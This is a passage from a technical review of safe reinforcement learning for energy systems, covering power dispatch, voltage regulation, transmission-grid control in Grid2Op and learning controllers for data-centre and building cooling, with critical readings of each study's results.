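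They do this by rewriting the critic as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem that contains both continuous and on-off variables. The critic's units are rectified linear units, each of which computes a weighted sum y of its inputs and outputs y if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The program describes each unit with an output h, an auxiliary variable k and an on-off variable z:

y = h − k, with h ≥ 0 and k ≥ 0,

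z = 1 forces h = 0, and z = 0 forces k = 0.

If y = 0.6, the only solution is h = 0.6 and k = 0, and if y = −0.4, it is h = 0 and k = 0.4. In both cases h equals the unit's output. The critic has three layers of 64 units, so representing it takes 192 on-off variables. The power balance and the limits on how fast generators may change their output are also linear, and Hou and colleagues add them to the same program. A standard solver then finds the best allowed action according to the critic.

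Suppose demand is 600 kW and the panels supply 100 kW. The grid connection can carry up to 30 kW in either direction, so the generators and the battery must supply between 470 and 530 kW. If an agent proposed 440 kW, a projection layer would choose the nearest combination of outputs that adds up to 470 kW. MIP-DQN compares all allowed combinations and may choose one that adds up to 500 kW if the critic assigns it a higher value.

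The program covers only one hour at a time. Together, the generators can raise their output by 400 kW an hour, so if demand rose by much more than that while the battery was empty, there would be no allowed action. The added limits also omit the battery's charge range, which one more linear constraint would cover.

### Imbalances in training and in use

At the end of training, MIP-DQN still had an average imbalance of 12 kW, with a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 15 kW, compared with averages between 65 and 807 kW for four standard algorithms. The mixed-integer program cannot be the reason for MIP-DQN's lower imbalance, because it is not used in training.

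Hou and colleagues then tested MIP-DQN and three of the standard algorithms on 30 days not used in training. They compared each algorithm's costs with the lowest possible cost, which they calculated with perfect knowledge of demand, solar output and prices.

| Algorithm | Average imbalance | Cost above the optimum | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIP-DQN | 0 kW | 13.7% | 17 s |
| TD3 | 60 kW | 31.5% | 4.9 s |
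| DDPG | 140 kW | 47.3% | 4.3 s |
| PPO | 150 kW | 52.4% | 4.3 s |

Reaching the optimum would require knowing the future, which no real controller can do, so part of the 13.7 percent is unavoidable. MIP-DQN took about four times as long to compute, which hardly matters for hourly decisions. Its computing time depends on the size of the critic, not the site, and a much larger critic could make the program too slow.

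In a second test with three batteries, the imbalance at the end of training was 17 kW. Most violations in training occurred on days with high peak demand. MIP-DQN still kept the balance when it ran on such a day, because the program enforces it every day. *A Mix-integer Programming Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Optimal Dispatch* (Hou, Salazar and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to batteries spread across a distribution network.

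### A linear model for voltage

The power balance is a simple sum, but voltage depends on the whole network. Hou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DistFlow Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Voltage Magnitude Regulation in Distribution Networks*, put a safety layer based on a network model between the agent and a simulated residential network. At each of the network's 18 nodes, the agent can use up to 50 kW of flexible power from sources such as batteries and electric cars. It tries to use as little of this power as possible while keeping the voltage within the required 95 to 105 percent of its nominal value.

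The model starts from the DistFlow equations, which describe power flow in networks that branch out from a single substation. For a line from node m to node n,

vₘ² − vₙ² = 2(rp + xq) + (r² + x²)i².

Here v is voltage, r and x are the line's resistance and reactance, and i is the current. The active power p does useful work, and the reactive power q flows back and forth between the supply and devices such as motors. Both are measured where they arrive at node n. The last term comes from losses in the line, which are usually small, so Hou and colleagues leave it out. The squared voltages then depend linearly on the agent's actions, and the layer can quickly calculate the nearest action that keeps every voltage within its limits.

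Without the losses, the predicted voltage is slightly too high. Suppose a group of houses draws 90 kW at the end of a 400-volt cable with a resistance of 0.1 ohms and negligible reactance, and a battery next to them supplies part of the demand:

| Battery power | Predicted voltage | Actual voltage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kW | 0.9421 | 0.9402 |
| 12 kW | 0.9500 | 0.9486 |
| 13.6 kW | 0.9511 | 0.9497 |
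| 14 kW | 0.9513 | 0.9500 |

According to the linear model, 12 kW from the battery is enough, but the battery actually needs to supply 14 kW to keep the voltage from being too low. Hou and colleagues therefore tighten the limits in the layer by a small margin ε.

### Violations and the size of the margin

With ε = 0.002, the agent caused no voltage violations in 1,000 training episodes. Three of the unprotected agents, which received only a penalty, had few violations after about 200 episodes but never eliminated them. The results were similar over 30 test days, with "Safe DDPG" using a safety layer learned from data:

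| Method | Average number of violations | Cost above the optimum | Computing time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistFlow layer | 0 | 11.6% | 29.0 s |
| TD3 | 14 | 35.9% | 15.7 s |
| DDPG | 15 | 37.2% | 15.7 s |
| Safe DDPG | 19 | 67.1% | 25.0 s |

The objective is to use as little flexible power as possible, and the optimum again assumes a perfect forecast. The DistFlow method needs about 0.3 seconds for each of the day's 96 decisions.

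The layer allowed violations in training with a margin of 0.001 but prevented them with margins of 0.002 and 0.005. Results were about 5 percent better with 0.002 than with 0.005, because a large margin rules out actions that would have been safe.

To check whether the same margin would work elsewhere, Hou and colleagues compared the linear model with actual voltages over a year of data for networks of different sizes:

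| Number of nodes | Smallest error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.00089 | 0.00163 |
| 34 | 0.00082 | 0.00175 |
| 69 | 0.00110 | 0.00172 |
| 124 | 0.00073 | 0.00188 |

They conclude that a margin of 0.002 is enough for all four. However, their formula applies the margin to the square of the voltage, and near the lower limit, 0.002 in the square corresponds to only about 0.001 in the voltage. In the cable example, this margin leads to the 13.6 kW in the third row, which is slightly too little. If the published errors refer to the voltage itself, as their description suggests, the margin would have to be about 0.0036 to cover the largest of them. The layer prevented all violations in the tests on the 18-node network, but the error figures do not show that it would do so on the larger networks.

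The layer also needs the network's correct resistances and layout. The error figures do not reflect mistakes in these data, though an operator's records may well contain some. A line fault would also change the layout.

### Recent evidence on voltage errors

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, the November 2026 review, reports a larger error of 0.0104 per unit, or about 2.4 volts on a 230-volt supply, as the largest voltage violation left after projection. The review takes this figure from a May 2026 paper by Nawaz, Mustafa and colleagues, *Physics-informed graph neural network surrogates for real-time transmission–distribution co-optimization*. That paper is about neural networks that stand in for a slow optimisation solver. The projection corrects the networks' predictions, and a conventional solver takes over where the limits must hold exactly. The figure shows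 that a projected result can still break a voltage limit, but it does not measure the error of a safety layer for an RL agent.

Recent work with penalties has reduced violations without eliminating them. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Active Distribution System Model Predictive Control* (2026), an agent with Lagrangian penalties controlled solar panels, batteries and car charging on a simulated network with 123 nodes. Its average voltage violation was 0.0002 per unit, compared with 0.0011 for an agent trained with the standard algorithm. In *Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination*, Huang, Yang and Wang (2026) train separate critics for voltage and line loading to give the agent a distinct signal about each limit. This reduced their measure of voltage violations by up to 80.5 percent compared with other methods.

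### Is enforcement at execution enough?

If an agent is trained entirely in a simulator, enforcing the limits at execution is enough to protect the real system, provided the constraint functions are accurate and an allowed action always exists. MIP-DQN violated the power balance during training but maintained it on all 30 test days. It remains unclear how much performance the policy loses by training without enforcement.

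A loss is likely because the critic learns to predict rewards without the limits that apply when the policy runs. Suppose MIP-DQN could discharge the battery at 18:00, before demand peaks at 19:00. In training, the actor often failed to meet such peaks without the battery and received a large penalty, so the critic gives early discharge a low value. When the policy runs, the mixed-integer program would prevent the imbalance by starting an expensive generator. Discharging early then costs the generator's fuel, which may be much less than the penalty, so MIP-DQN may keep energy in the battery that would have been better used at 18:00.

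None of the studies above measured this loss. MIP-DQN's 13.7 percent and the DistFlow method's 11.6 percent come from different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show when to enforce limits. In the voltage study, the agents trained without a protective layer were also tested without one. A fair test would train one agent with the DistFlow layer and another without it, then run both with the layer.

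The loss probably depends on how strongly one decision affects later ones. The battery and the limits on changing output link each hour to the next at the site with generators. The voltage task has no such link, since using flexible power now does not reduce the amount available later. An agent there could even propose zero flexible power at every step and leave every correction to the layer. The layer would add power only when a voltage was about to leave its range, and it would make the smallest correction, measured by the sum of squares. The trained agent may do better than this by drawing on the nodes where a given amount of power has the greatest effect, but Hou and colleagues do not report the comparison, so we cannot tell how much the agent contributes.

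Training with an accurate layer can still help. The proof by Oh and colleagues, described in the section on microgrids, supports using the same filter in both training and execution. Hou and colleagues attribute part of the DistFlow method's good performance to the better training data that the layer produces. Their agent learns only from corrected actions, an approach that failed for the robot arm in the OptLayer study. They argue that it works here because TD3 can learn from actions that its own policy did not propose. Shi, Feng and colleagues (2023) report in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Safety Layer* that a safety layer also improved the policies themselves when several agents shared voltage control.

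Training with an inaccurate safety layer can be worse than training without one. Safe DDPG uses the learned linear layer of Dalal and colleagues. In the scheduling study, it started training with smaller imbalances than MIP-DQN but, unlike MIP-DQN, never reduced them much further. In the voltage study, it ended with more violations and much higher costs than ordinary DDPG. Hou and colleagues explain that the inaccurate layer moved actions in the wrong direction and filled the agent's records with misleading examples. Leaving such a layer out of training would avoid this damage, but the layer would be no more reliable at execution.

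The DistFlow layer also adds computing time: about 13 seconds per simulated day compared with TD3, or less than four hours over 1,000 training episodes if each lasts a day. MIP-DQN would have to solve a mixed-integer program at every training step, and Hou and colleagues give longer training as the drawback.

Other recent methods also add protection after training. *Safe Imitation Learning-based Optimal Energy Storage Systems Dispatch in Distribution Networks* (2024) combines RL with imitation of expert decisions during offline training. In his doctoral thesis, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Optimal Distribution Networks Operation* (2025), Hou explains that a safety layer then filters the trained policy's actions, including in situations the expert data did not cover. The November 2026 review describes another system in which the agent proposes a dispatch and a conventional power-flow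 solver checks it before the operator receives it. Such a check can use the full equations instead of a linear model because it has to run only once per decision, not at every training step.

If an agent continues to learn on the real network, its limits must be enforced during learning too. *Augmented Lagrangian-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Approach for Distribution System Volt/VAR Control* (2024) proposes such an agent to control devices that regulate voltage through reactive power. The agent first trains offline on historical data and an approximate model, which makes its early decisions on the network safer. It then learns online without a model, using adjustable penalties to constrain voltage violations.

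## Transmission grid operation: rare faults and unfamiliar networks

The networks in the previous section kept the same layout throughout training and testing. On a transmission grid, which carries power over long distances at high voltage, operators can change the layout to redirect power, and faults change it without warning. A trained policy may therefore have to control a network that differs from any it was trained on.

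The agent must keep every line within its thermal limit. A line's loading is its current as a percentage of that limit. Power divides among parallel paths according to their electrical properties, so one line can be overloaded while another has spare capacity. To relieve the overloaded line, the agent can shift generation from one power station to another (redispatching), reduce wind or solar output (curtailment), or switch lines on and off. It can also rearrange a substation, where every line, generator and load connects to one of two busbars. Moving some of them to the second busbar splits the substation in two and sends power along other routes.

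Switching is cheaper than redispatching, but the number of options grows quickly. A substation with n connected elements has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 arrangements other than its current one. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), a set of test problems developed with grid operators, gives 63 for a substation with seven elements and more than 65,000 for one large substation.

### How one overload spreads

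Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 80 MW each into a city. If lightning disconnects one of them, the new flow on each remaining line is approximately

new flow = old flow + L × (flow on the lost line),

where L is the share of the lost line's power that moves to that line. Here L is 0.5, so each of the two lines carries 80 + 0.5 × 80 = 120 MW. If nobody relieves them, protective equipment disconnects both, and the city loses its supply. On a larger grid, the power would move to lines further away and could overload those in turn.

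Operators have emergency procedures for such cases, but they first have to decide which measure to apply and when. *AI Ups Response Time when the Grid Goes Down* (2019), from the US national laboratory PNNL, warns that this decision sometimes takes too long and cites a 2011 blackout that affected about 2.7 million customers.

### Training in Grid2Op

Much of the research uses Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE that calculates the flows in a whole network every five minutes. The Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) contests, for programs that keep a simulated grid running, are also based on it. RTE and its partner ChaLearn hosted the 2019 contest. The winning team used RL and imitation learning, according to its leader's announcement, *GEIRINA Wins Championship in AI Competition*.

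*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the 2026 contest. A line trips after more than three consecutive steps loaded above 100 percent, or immediately above 200 percent. After switching a line or rearranging a substation, the controller must wait three steps before changing the same one again. The simulator also has an "opponent" that disconnects lines without warning, about once every 32 hours in each of three regions.

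A simulator is a better place to train than a real grid, where early mistakes would cause blackouts. It also provides far more practice. One agent in *MARL2GRID-TR* needed about 10 million steps to learn redispatching, equivalent to about 95 years of decisions made every five minutes. The simulator's opponent can cause more than 250 outages per region in a simulated year.

### A policy with a one-step safety check

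Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, combines a trained policy with a safety layer that simulates each proposed action one step ahead. If the simulation shows any line loaded above 98 percent, the layer blocks the action and the grid is left unchanged for that step. A plain policy chooses grid actions directly, while a two-level policy first chooses a goal for the network's layout. Neither learns about the limits from the safety layer, which operates only during execution.

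Malik trained the policies on a grid with 14 substations. The stress test there disconnected a line by force, and a further test used a larger grid without retraining. All figures are averages per episode, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps, or less than 17 hours:

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Blocked actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Plain policy | 164.3 | 92% | none |
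| | Plain policy with safety layer | 187.6 | 89% | not reported |
| | Random actions with safety layer | 102.1 | 96% | not reported |
| Forced outage | Plain policy | 50.4 | 121% | none |
| | Plain policy with safety layer | 158.0 | 114% | 23.6 |
| | Two-level policy with safety layer | 200.0 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Larger grid | Plain policy | 200.0 | 88% | none |
| | Safety layer only | 200.0 | 91% | 18.8 |
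| | Two-level policy alone | 200.0 | 98% | none |
| | Two-level policy with safety layer | 200.0 | 87% | 12.4 |

A policy can do badly outside familiar conditions. Under forced outages, the plain policy survived for about four hours on average, compared with almost 14 in normal running. Adding the safety layer more than tripled its survival time, but the peak loading still averaged 114 percent, well above the 98 percent limit that the layer was supposed to enforce. A safety layer kept the grid within its limits with one policy but not with another, which contradicts Malik's description of safety in this design as independent of the quality of the policy.

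The two-level policy with the safety layer survived all 20 stress-test episodes. The layer blocked an average of 0.25 actions per episode, or five in total, so at least 15 episodes ran without intervention. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the policy. Malik did not report results for the two-level policy without the layer under forced outages, which would have settled the question. By the calculation used earlier for a test year, 20 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 percent.

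On the larger grid, every controller, including the plain policy, survived to the end, so this test provides little evidence about the value of the safety layer. The combination's peak loading was one percentage point lower than the plain policy's. In a separate test on another unfamiliar grid, the combination did less well, surviving 190.2 steps on average. It lost 196 steps in total over 20 episodes, which could mean one early blackout or several later ones.

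The paper's exact figures are less reliable because some basic points are unclear. It describes the safety-only controller on the larger grid as the plain policy with a safety layer in one place and as random actions with a safety layer in another. It also gives this grid 59 lines in one place and 118 buses in another, but in *MARL2GRID-TR* the 59-line grid has 36 substations and the 118-substation grid has 186 lines. Malik does not explain how a neural network with one output for each line of the small grid can choose among the lines of a larger one. The text also contains a leftover instruction to insert the charts.

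Marchesini and colleagues had much less success with larger networks. Their best learning method kept the 14-substation grid running for 79 percent of an episode on average, but it failed to control the 118-substation grid by switching, even though it trained there. Their episodes lasted a week or longer, and their agents could rearrange substations, which makes the task much harder than Malik's. They explain that useful switching sequences are extremely rare among so many options, and that an action that relieves one area often overloads a distant line. Redispatching was easier, and the best agent kept the large grid running for 67 percent of an episode.

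### What a one-step check can miss

In the stress test, the forced outage could overload lines before the agent acted. The safety layer then blocked proposals that would have left a line loaded above 98 percent, but its fallback of doing nothing could also leave the overload in place. The layer should instead choose the action that reduces the overload most, even if no single action removes it. Malik's main text describes a search for a corrective action, but according to the appendix, the layer does nothing.

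A series of individually harmless actions can also weaken the grid. According to the appendix, the agent can only do nothing or disconnect a single line, although the main text also mentions reconnecting lines and redispatching. If the appendix is right, random actions may disconnect one line after another, each passing the check, until the network cannot handle the next rise in demand. This could be why random actions with the safety layer lasted only 102 steps in normal operation, fewer than the plain policy lasted without the layer.

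The check also doesn't account for the next fault. Suppose three lines into the city carry 60 MW each, and the agent disconnects one to relieve a line elsewhere. The other two now carry 90 MW each, which is within their limits, so the action passes. If a storm then disconnects one of them, the last line carries 180 MW. With all three lines in service, the same storm would have left two lines at 90 MW. The agent could reconnect the line it switched off, but if the storm comes right after the switching, the waiting period uses up most of the time before the last line trips.

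The European rule described at the start requires a grid to be able to withstand any fault on a prepared list. To meet it, a safety layer would have to repeat its simulation of each proposed action for every fault on the list. If the list contains every single-line outage, a grid with 186 lines would need up to 186 simulations per action. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that their test problems do not explicitly include this requirement.

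Malik suggests checking several steps ahead, especially for overloads that spread with a delay. Krame Kadurha and colleagues did this in their contest entry, a controller with no learned policy. The controller simulates each candidate action for two steps. If a line is already overloaded and the planned action would not keep the grid running for eight steps, it looks for an action that would keep it running longer. The controller completed 706 of 764 simulated weeks with the eight-step check and 688 without it. 99 percent of decisions took less than 0.77 seconds, so there is time for such a check.

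Even an eight-step simulation does not account for unannounced outages. Under the rules, the opponent's attack is cancelled if one of the lines it could target in that region is already out of service. The team used this rule to avoid attacks by having the controller keep one such line disconnected in each region whenever it could. Over the 764 weeks, the grid suffered 62 attacks, compared with 2,378 when the controller did not disconnect these lines.

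Disconnecting lines in advance would not keep a real storm away, and it would leave the grid with fewer alternatives. The result without this trick is therefore more informative about real faults. The controller completed 679 weeks, or 89 percent, with an average of about three attacks per week. Krame Kadurha and colleagues tested only one network and one pattern of faults, so the controller could still fail on others.

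They also tried adding learned components to propose actions, rank them or choose them directly. None brought a detectable benefit, and the policy that chose actions directly performed worse after training than before. The statistical models they trained to predict whether the grid would survive the hours after an outage ranked actions only slightly better than chance. The performance on this task therefore came from a good simulation and conventional optimisation rather than from RL, although the team points out that other learning methods might do better.

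### The case for violations in simulated training

Strict limits can make learning harder. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a bare signal of "allowed" or "not allowed" gives the agent no direction. Many of an untrained agent's actions break some limit, and the signal is the same whether one line is overloaded or ten. The agent may then settle early for a cautious but poor policy.

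Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the hard limits with a second objective. The agent minimises

J = J_op + κ · J_safe,

where J_op covers the operating goals and κ sets the weight of safety. For each step, the safety part adds up two shares:

α_v × (share of buses outside their voltage range) + α_l × (share of lines above their thermal limit).

J_safe is the average of this sum over all steps. On the grid with 59 lines, one overloaded line contributes 1/59 to the second share and ten contribute 10/59, so the agent can tell when an action has reduced the number of overloads, even if some remain. But the formula counts violations without measuring their size. Reducing a line's loading from 190 to 101 percent leaves the sum unchanged, although the line is then barely above its limit.

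The algorithm trains one critic to predict rewards and another to predict safety costs. Every 200 steps during training, a language model reviews stored actions that earned a low reward and suggests alternatives. The simulator carries out each valid suggestion and stores the actual result as an additional example. The finished policy runs without the language model.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, and with a method that learns from corrective actions found by one-step simulations:

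| Grid | Method | Steps survived | Steps with an overload | Steps with a voltage violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 substations | SAC | 518 | 2.49% | 7.07% |
| | One-step corrections | 514 | 0.45% | 3.99% |
| | Zhang and colleagues | 1,028 | 0.82% | 1.44% |
| 118 substations | SAC | 92 | 1.03% | 4.34% |
| | One-step corrections | 69 | 0.94% | 4.98% |
| | Zhang and colleagues | 357 | 0.42% | 1.73% |

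The remaining violations would be serious on a real grid. On the larger network, they amount to about six minutes of overload and 25 minutes of voltage violations a day. These rates cover only the time before the grid collapsed, about 30 hours on average. On the smaller grid, one-step corrections led to the fewest overloads but only half the survival time, which also suggests that relieving the present overload is not enough.

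It is also unclear how much the safety objective contributed to the lower violation rates. The policy receives a penalty only when the predicted safety cost exceeds a threshold. The paper sets this threshold at 1 but restricts the prediction to values between 0 and 1, so the penalty is always zero. The lower rates would then have to come from something else, such as the language model's suggestions.

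The evidence that constraints can hinder learning is stronger. On the 14-substation grid, Marchesini and colleagues trained the same method with and without Lagrangian penalties, the adjustable penalty weights described earlier. Without them, the agents survived 79 percent of an episode. With a constraint on unmet demand and disconnected areas, they survived 19 percent, about the same as doing nothing. With a constraint on overloads, they survived only 4 percent. One possible reason is that the overload constraint limits the total overload per episode, so a poor policy can satisfy it if the grid collapses before many overloads accumulate.

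Agents can also learn from practising in dangerous states. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini recorded the states in which an agent's actions led to trouble and restarted some training episodes from them. The share of these restarts fell to zero during training. On a simulated grid with six substations, the method improved both the reward and the safety of several algorithms, including some with Lagrangian penalties. Such training requires a simulator, because no operator could repeatedly bring a real grid to the edge of a blackout.

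These are good reasons to allow violations in a simulator, where an overload does no physical damage, but on a live grid the same exploration would overload real lines. The lack of direction does not justify this, because a safety layer can provide the missing information without carrying out the action. It calculates the loading of every line when it simulates a proposed action, so a designer can use the predicted overload to reduce the agent's reward. For the robot arm, Pham and colleagues used a similar penalty that grew with the size of each violation.

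A method can also allow violations in training and still prevent them in execution. MIP-DQN, the scheduling method in the previous section, was trained with penalties for violations but enforced hard limits when it ran. Zhang and colleagues propose using their method for decision support, where existing simulators would check its suggestions and an operator might be involved.

### RL on live power networks

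There is little evidence from live networks. The 2025 version of the review by Su and colleagues lists RL controllers that run real gas turbines, cooling systems and coal-fired power stations, but none that controls a power network. DEWA, Dubai's electricity and water utility, and Siemens Energy developed the turbine controller in 2019 and installed it on four turbines, where it adjusts their operation using a digital twin.

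The coal system, DeepThermal, trained only on one to two years of operating records from its plants. It ran at four power stations in China and raised combustion efficiency by up to 0.52 percent in tests of 60 to 90 minutes. It used Lagrangian penalties to handle its limits. Su and colleagues do not say whether the system changed the settings itself or advised the operators, or what checked its choices. They treat all deployed RL as safe RL, reasoning that any method in practical use must avoid violations. That requirement is reasonable, but they give no violation counts to show that the turbine and coal plant controllers met it.

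The closest case to a live power network is in Jiangsu, China. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes a prototype in the control centre of the provincial company of State Grid, the Chinese grid operator. Every five minutes, the prototype exchanged data with the energy management system, the software operators use to monitor and control the grid. The agent proposed ways to regulate voltage and reduce losses without overloading lines, and took less than 20 milliseconds per decision. But the reported evidence consists of numerical tests on snapshots of the real grid, which show that the agent could calculate suitable actions from live data but do not establish that its commands ever reached the equipment.

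Grid Mind, an earlier voltage-control agent, had an advisory role, supporting operators' decisions (*Grid Mind* project page). Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it in simulation and tested it on tens of thousands of scenarios for a 14-bus network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) re-examined the experiment and found that the agent had learned two sets of generator voltages that worked in every scenario. Even with all loads at 120 percent of normal, the lowest voltage in this network was about 1.01 times its nominal value, so the agent never had to deal with low voltage. Its success on many similar scenarios is therefore little evidence that it could handle an unfamiliar fault.

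Su and colleagues consider safe RL unsuitable for the core dispatch of a power grid because it may occasionally break limits, and they recommend model-based methods instead. They also rule it out for protective relays, which must respond within milliseconds to every kind of fault. For other tasks, they suggest starting with microgrids and buildings before moving to regional grids.

Marchesini and colleagues are more optimistic about grid operation, but want offline simulation, safety filters and a period in "shadow mode" before wider use. In shadow mode, an agent receives live data and proposes actions that nobody carries out. This would expose it to real measurements and outages at no risk to customers. Operators would still need a simulator to judge what the agent's actions would have done, since the real grid responds only to their own actions.

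## Cooling plants: learning on equipment in use

There is more evidence from working equipment for cooling plants than for power networks. Several teams have let learning controllers run cooling in working data centres and commercial buildings, and in at least two cases the controller also explored on the live system.

In a large cooling plant, air handlers blow warm indoor air over coils filled with chilled water. The water carries the heat to a chiller, a refrigeration machine that transfers it to a second water loop, and a cooling tower releases it outdoors. The controller sets temperatures, flows and the number of machines in use. Running the tower harder uses more energy there but less in the chiller. The best balance depends on the weather and the amount of heat, so fixed rules usually waste some energy. The limits include a maximum temperature for the supply water or the air around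 the servers, an allowed range of flows, and how often a chiller may switch on and off.

### From recommendations to direct control at Google

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind developed a system that recommended cooling settings for data centres. Operators checked each recommendation and carried it out themselves. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a reported 40 percent cut in cooling energy. But operators found the recommendations took too much effort to implement, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). By August 2018, the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres, under the operators' supervision.

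Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that different combinations of settings would produce, and the system chooses the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that satisfy the limits.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Before the cloud software sends an action to the plant, it estimates its confidence in each candidate, discards those with low confidence, and checks its choice against limits defined by the operators. The data centre's own control system then checks the action against a separate list of limits. If a bug in the cloud software lets an unsafe action through, the local check can still stop it, unless the local list lacks the limit that the action breaks.

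While the plant runs, the cloud software stays in constant contact with it and monitors it for violations. If the system breaks a limit, it automatically and gradually falls back to a neutral state. The rules that previously ran the plant remain available as a backup, and operators can override the system or switch it off at any time. Because the automatic fallback starts only after a violation, it protects the plant only if a brief violation does no lasting harm. Google also confined the system to a narrow operating range, which gave up some of the possible savings.

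Google reported that the plants used 12 percent less energy per unit of cooling when direct control began, and about 30 percent less nine months later. The baseline is the plants' past performance, so changes in weather or equipment may explain part of the improvement. Gamble and Gao describe the system as safe but do not say how often it broke a limit or fell back.

They also never call it reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a confirmed case, since it may be a form of predictive control. However, a team from DeepMind, Google and the building-management provider Trane writes that its own core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). The Google system also kept learning from new plant data, so it probably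 counts as RL in a broad sense. It is unclear whether it ever tried uncertain actions on purpose, but the rule against low-confidence actions suggests it rarely did.

### Three hours of exploration on a server floor

A separate Google team did explore on purpose. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes their work on a server floor with dozens of air handlers. A PID controller normally adjusts each handler's fan and water valve. The team wanted to keep the air in front of the servers close to a target temperature, and the air pressure close to a level that keeps cool air flowing through the servers, while using as little power and water as possible.

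The learning controller started with a model that predicted no change at all, whatever the fans and valves did. To find out what they do, it moved each one at random every 30 seconds:

u(next) = u + v, cut off at u_min and u_max, with v drawn evenly from −Δ to +Δ.

Here u is the fan speed or valve opening. The range from u_min to u_max came from past operation, and Δ limited each change because large jumps can wear out the equipment. Suppose a valve is 50 percent open and Δ is 2 percentage points. After ten minutes, or 20 steps, it will typically be about 5 points from where it started. The unprotected agent at the heat and power site made much larger random jumps between steps.

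Neither bound refers to temperature. At first, the controller could not predict whether a combination of settings would overheat the servers, and the safe range only ensured that each individual setting was familiar. The random movements were independent, which probably helped too, because each temperature depends on up to six nearby air handlers, and these are unlikely to all drift towards too little cooling at once.

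Three hours of exploration were enough to fit a linear model of the server floor. Setting up the cooling of a new floor by existing methods typically takes weeks. Every 30 seconds, the controller used the model to plan ahead and carried out only the first step of the plan. This is model predictive control with a learned model, which Lazic and colleagues also describe as model-based RL.

The exploration produced better data than normal operation. A model trained on a week of PID records had 56 times as much data, but its control costs were 7 percent higher. The PID controllers had kept the floor so steady that the records contained little information about the effects of other fan and valve settings. A third model was trained on three hours in which the controller always chose the action it currently estimated to be best. Its costs were 27 percent higher than those of the model trained on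 random exploration, and they remained higher when the team compared periods with similar water temperatures and server loads.

Lazic and colleagues call the exploration safe and show an example run, but they do not report how often any temperature exceeded its limit. During about a day of control with the best model, temperature was within 0.25 degrees of its target while pressure was also close to its target in 86 percent of the data. The remaining 14 percent may have included violations. The controller had hard limits for the fans and valves, but only a penalty for temperatures that missed their target.

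The team estimated that the method could save about 9 percent of the floor's cooling costs. They compared roughly one day under the method with a week under the PID controllers, and they note that a precise estimate would require longer tests.

### Live trials in two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues ran much longer trials, of three months each, at two sites. One was a chiller plant that served several buildings on a university campus. The other cooled a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The agent and the ordinary rule-based controller controlled the cooling on alternate days. The team left out the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

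Every five minutes, the agent chose 12 settings, such as the water temperature of each chiller and the number of pumps. It had to respect 59 limits on the settings themselves, which the software enforced by removing any candidate that broke one. Another 24 limits applied to measured values, such as the temperature of the supply water, and these depend on how the plant responds. Ten neural networks, trained separately, predicted each of these values over the next 15 minutes. An action passed if

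μ + σ ≤ u,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ their standard deviation and u the limit.

Suppose the supply water may not exceed 7.2 degrees. An action with an average prediction of 6.8 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.2 passes, because the sum is 7.0. An action with an average of 7.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4 fails because the sum is 7.4, even though the average is within the limit. The margin therefore grows when the networks' predictions differ more, which tends to happen with actions rarely used at the plant.

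One standard deviation is a modest margin, because if the prediction errors were normally distributed with that standard deviation, an action that only just passed would break the limit 16 percent of the time. The networks may also agree on a wrong prediction. In the terms used earlier, the limits on settings were hard, and those on measured values were closer to chance constraints without a stated probability. Luo and colleagues considered it impossible to guarantee limits on future measurements, and small violations were acceptable at these sites. They had also considered penalties, but found it very hard to choose how large to make them.

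In 95 percent of decisions, the agent added a margin for uncertainty to each action's predicted energy use and chose the action with the lowest total. In the other 5 percent, about 14 times a day, it explored by subtracting the margin instead, which favoured promising actions with uncertain effects. Exploratory actions had to pass the same checks as all others.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes this agent as trained offline, because exploring a live building is expensive and unsafe. After that offline start, the team retrained it every day on the latest data from the plant, so training and execution happened at the same time, and the same filter had to keep the plant within its limits during both. For some relationships, the agent learned better when the team discarded all records from the ordinary controller, even though they outnumbered the rest by about ten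 to one. That controller had varied its settings so little that the networks had learned to ignore the effects of actions.

The agent used 9 percent less energy than the ordinary controller on the campus and 13 percent less in the mixed-use building. In the trial for which Luo and colleagues show results, it respected the limits on measured values most of the time, about as often as the ordinary controller did. Both controllers broke some limits that turned out to be too strict, and the team and Trane then relaxed them. The trial therefore suggests that the agent was about as safe as the controller it replaced, which is a weaker result than keeping to every limit.

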